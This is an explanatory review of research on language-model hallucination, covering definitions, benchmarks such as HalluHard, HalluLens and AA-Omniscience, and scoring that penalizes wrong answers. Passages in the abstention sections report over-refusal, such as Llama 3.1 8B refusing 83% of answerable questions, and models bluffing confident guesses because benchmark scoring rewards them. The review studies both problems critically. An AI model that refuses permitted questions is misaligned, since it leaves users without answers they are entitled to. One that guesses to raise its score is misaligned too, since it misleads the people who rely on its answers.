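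Context-aware decoding similarly compares predictions with and without the supplied text. Suppose a model that has read the Ebola article gives "2019" a probability of 30% and "2021" a probability of 40%. Without the article, it gives them 5% and 50%. A simple version of the method squares each year's probability with the article and divides the result by its probability without the article. This gives 1.8 for "2019" and 0.32 for "2021", so the model now writes the correct year.

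The survey's metric based on two language models flags hallucinated tokens using almost the same comparison as this decoder, so it would be a poor choice for testing it. Huang adds that the decoder can increase factual errors while improving faithfulness. For example, if the article had given the wrong year, that year's probability would have depended on the article more than any other year's.

Version 6 also describes a self-reflection loop that Ji and others published in 2023. The model first writes down background knowledge for a question and scores it for factuality. If the score is too low, the model revises the knowledge and scores it again. It then drafts an answer from the knowledge, and scores and revises the answer in the same way. A final check uses entailment to judge whether the answer addresses the question. If it doesn't, the whole loop starts over.

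The weak point is that the model supplies both the knowledge and the corrections. If it has wrongly memorized 2021 as the year of the Ebola approval, it may accept that date every time it checks. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that tried again without outside feedback kept their errors or added new ones. Those tests did not directly concern factual questions, but they are a reason to prefer checks that bring in new evidence.

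### Retrieval and web search in current systems

Huang reviewed 116 works on reducing hallucination without retraining the model, including supporting studies and benchmarks. The review groups methods by whether they act on the evidence a model receives, its token probabilities, its internal activations, the claims in its draft or its decision to answer. The studies differ too much in tasks, models and definitions to calculate an average effect, and their results can't be used to rank the groups. Only methods that act on the evidence a model receives, and revision methods that search for evidence, can supply a fact the model doesn't know.

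Search helps a lot when the answer is recent. FreshPrompt, a method that places search results in the prompt, raised GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions about changing facts and false premises by 47.0 percentage points under strict grading, which requires every statement in an answer to be right. When only the main answer had to be correct, the gain was 31.4 points. Adding more search results helped less and less. Going from one result to five added 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added 2.0.

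Web search has almost eliminated hallucination on short factual questions. GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harder test from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. Outside coding, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims.

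An LLM judge then looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, is cited incorrectly, or doesn't support the claim, so even a true statement with the wrong citation counts. In coding, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and any one of them fails the whole response.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. Both date from late 2025.

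| Domain | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT. Two of the eight rates rose slightly, but each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so both rises could be due to chance. The averages also mix different measures, because the coding rate is a share of responses and the others are shares of claims.

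Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones correctly. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support was still 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to many papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that sees only an abstract may guess at the details.

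Opus's lower rate than GPT's may similarly reflect easier sources as well as more careful use of them. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, which are harder to summarize correctly without the full text.

The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with the human consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An error rate of around 12% is small compared with Opus's improvement on research questions, but it matters for differences of a few points.

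Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose with each turn in the domains that required citations. This resembles exposure bias, since the model is continuing from its own mistakes. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Version 6 of the survey lists step-by-step reasoning as another way to reduce hallucination, and Fan and colleagues found that it helped some models. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting, though its rate was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. More reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more claims, which gives a model more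 chances to be wrong.

A separate test used 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either real but obscure or invented. The models declined to answer more often about the invented items and hallucinated more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but often not enough to make it correct.

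## The open problems the authors name and where they stand

Ji and colleagues list ten open problems, four about metrics and six about mitigation. They want metrics that locate each unsupported stretch of text and label it intrinsic or extrinsic, because one output often contains both. The labeling rule they suggest is looser than their own definitions. Under that rule, a stretch is intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical" and extrinsic if it doesn't appear in the source, so an invented fact fits both labels.

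The survey also calls for automatic fact-checking of extrinsic hallucinations. Wikipedia covers only a small part of what is known, and it is hard to tell which pages on the wider web to trust. Even with the right evidence, the checking models of the time had trouble with negations, numbers and comparisons. Finally, the survey calls for metrics that work across tasks and metrics that weight errors as readers do. Readers notice a wrong name more than a wrong pronoun, and someone about to sign an employment contract looks at the numbers first.

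On mitigation, the authors ask for data cleaning that works for every task and for more attention to numerals. In their example, a medical guideline suggests a target oxygen saturation of 92% to 96% for COVID-19 patients, but a summary gives 82% to 86%, an error that could be fatal. Models also struggled to encode long sources and produced contradictions in long replies. The authors call for better reasoning about the source and more control over how much unsupported content a model adds. They describe extrinsic hallucination as "somewhat overlooked" because it is harder to reduce.

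Version 6 of the preprint adds five open problems for LLMs: hallucination in models that also take images, hallucination on rare topics and in rare languages, getting models to admit ignorance, the side effects of mitigation, and the lack of a theory of hallucination.

### Extrinsic hallucination and factuality

The survey's original definition of hallucination depends on a source, so it fits poorly when people question an LLM directly. For LLMs, version 6 widens the definition to include output that departs from world knowledge as well as from the input.

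Two other surveys had made a similar change in 2023. Lei Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucination, which contradicts or fabricates facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the instructions, the context or the output's own logic. Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinations by whether they conflict with the input, the context or established facts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rejects this approach. Ji is joint first author, and Bang and Pascale Fung also worked on both papers, so three of the survey's authors now oppose a definition that its version 6 adopted about a year earlier. *HalluLens* defines extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes, and intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input. It treats factual error as a separate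 problem.

In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This became false after the 2024 Paris Games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

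One argument for the separation is that the two faults need different remedies. Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks, while declining to answer only avoids the hallucination. Another is that facts can be disputed or change. Bang and colleagues found such cases in TruthfulQA. According to its answer key, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which stopped being true for a time when Thailand decriminalized the drug. They estimate that more than 200 answers by Llama 3.1 405B, about a quarter of the test, were marked wrong in the multiple-choice version but could have been correct.

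The main counterargument is that users need true answers. Under the HalluLens definition, a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A web corpus supports most popular myths, so a model could repeat them without hallucinating. Version 6's broader definition covers these errors.

The new categories also don't match the old ones. The survey's standard example of an extrinsic hallucination was the claim about Chinese vaccine trials in the Ebola summary, but Bang and colleagues describe unsupported additions to a supplied text as intrinsic. Their definition of extrinsic could also cover the claim if the training data doesn't support it.

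Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most models, so HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that nearly every advanced model has trained on it.

### What the HalluLens tests found

HalluLens has three tests of extrinsic hallucination. PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages, divided equally among ten levels of difficulty. Because the answers should be in the training data, a refusal counts as a fault, but is counted separately from a wrong answer. LongWiki uses 250 questions that need answers of at least a paragraph, and each claim in an answer is checked against Wikipedia. Both tests generate new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train on them in advance.

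The NonExistentRefusal test consists of questions about things that don't exist. One part covers 8,000 invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, with names made by recombining real ones. The other covers 1,950 invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model fails if its reply treats the thing as real.

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives results for five of them, in percent.

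| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong when answered | Correct overall | LongWiki score (F1) | Invented species and medicines accepted | Invented businesses, events and products accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 62.0 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 51.0 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 13.4 |
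| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 75.5 | 24.2 | 47.8 | 90.9 | 76.1 |

No model did best on everything. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers and wrote the best long ones, but it accepted about two thirds of the invented species and medicines. Llama 3.1 405B accepted few invented names, but it also refused more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer. All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses, events and products. (The paper's text says the reverse, but its table is clear.)

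How often a model refuses to answer depends on more than its size. Llama 3.3 70B refused 20% of the short questions, while Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, refused 52%. Llama 3.3 70B also accepted more invented names, 41% against 24% on average.

The definitions separate hallucination from factual error more cleanly than PreciseWikiQA's short questions do. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia may match another page in the training data, and by definition it would then not be a hallucination. In practice, PreciseWikiQA measures factual accuracy on questions with answers in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues found that it ranks models much like SimpleQA, which they class as a factuality test.

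NonExistentRefusal avoids this problem because an invented bookstore is absent from both the world and the training data. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* later applied the same idea to newer models, giving 57 of them 200 invented species names and the option to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models invented a classification in 34% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The larger GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5 nano, at 2.5%.

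### Why models guess

Two open questions in version 6 of the survey are whether there is a lower bound on hallucination and how hallucination relates to generating text one token at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer partial answers to both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

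Their argument begins with pretraining. Suppose a test contains true statements, drawn as they occur in an error-free training corpus, and an equal share of random false ones. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − *V*/*E* − δ

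Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual total probability.

Every false statement the model accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so a model that accepts many of them will also generate many. If the model instead rejects many true statements, calibration requires the rejected statements to have a large total probability. Each true one gets at most 1/*E*, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

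If a model has never seen a person's birthday, it gives the one right date and the 364 wrong ones a probability of 1/365 each. These are all below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated in this sense, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If asked to name a date, the model will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the lower bound on errors depends on the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model just after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

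The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database combined with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they proved that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every input. They define hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a function that gives the correct answers. "I don't know" would seem to count as a hallucination under that definition, which may be why the two results look more opposed than they are.

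### Scoring that rewards abstention

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40. Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

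| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

The same reversal occurs with real models on PreciseWikiQA. GPT-4o answered 52.6% of all the questions correctly and 43.3% incorrectly, while Llama 3.1 405B answered 31.6% correctly and 11.6% incorrectly. GPT-4o is more accurate, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives Llama a higher score, 20.0 to 9.3 per 100 questions.

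Kalai and colleagues propose including in each question a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the preprint mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one that is 70% sure should abstain, because it can expect −0.2 points from answering.

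Earlier tests had also penalized errors, but most did not tell the model. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the instructions of benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the other benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score that response below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

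The argument shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but it doesn't measure how much benchmark scores affect how companies train their models. The preprint reproduces an OpenAI result in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. That result fits the argument but doesn't show that scoring caused the decline.

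Changing public benchmarks might also leave other incentives in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the reward models used in training can favour long, confident answers too. A developer could publish results under the new scoring rule and still train with a reward that favours confident guessing.

### Current results on abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which ranges from −100 to 100. Refusals count as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

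When Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, it reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads version 1.1 with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Models also score almost the same on the public and private questions, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

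The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The table compares two of the leading models. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Main score | Hallucination rate |
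|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 70% |

Fable answers about 90% of the questions and gets roughly a quarter of those answers wrong, so its rate of about 70% doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong. It has the highest accuracy of any model listed, but it guesses much more often than Carbon when it lacks the answer. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would score about 45 for Carbon and about 2 for Fable.

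The hallucination rate is also a poor measure on its own, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score.

Developers of other benchmarks seem to be starting to penalize hallucination. Artificial Analysis now checks work on Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, against the source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalizes bluffing but doesn't reward a model for identifying what it couldn't establish.

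Models can also abstain too often, and version 6 warned that mitigation could make them "overly conservative". In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of answerable questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing a more general trade-off of this kind, in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. It notes that no framework exists for deciding between the two.

### Reasoning and long text

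Ji and colleagues suggested handling long sources with Longformer, an architecture designed for long inputs. Current models can take in far more text, and Artificial Analysis tests them on documents of up to 100,000 tokens, but using the text correctly is harder than taking it in.

Recent models seem to do this well on short news articles. Bang and colleagues report that in December 2024 many leading models had hallucination rates below 5% on a summarization leaderboard run by the company Vectara, with GPT-4o at 1.5%. But a trained classifier produced those figures, and such metrics agree only weakly with human ratings, so the true rates could be higher.

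Models do worse when the supplied text is misleading or incomplete. FaithEval, another benchmark that Bang and colleagues review, has 4,900 questions about passages that lack the answer, contradict one another or conflict with common knowledge. Models often answered from common knowledge when the passage said something else, and they answered confidently when the passage didn't contain the answer. Newer models were not necessarily more faithful.

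A related benchmark, ANAH-v2, partly meets the need described in the survey for metrics that distinguish types of error. It labels each sentence of an answer as contradictory, unverifiable or free of hallucination. The first two labels correspond closely to the survey's intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, though they don't locate the faulty words within a sentence.

Step-by-step reasoning has fixed some errors that models make about their input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models receive text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't receive the individual letters unless they write them out.

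*HalluWorld*, a benchmark from May 2026, found that frontier models had almost stopped making mistakes about what they could perceive directly. They still made mistakes on harder reasoning tasks that depended on memory or on working out what would happen next (forward simulation).
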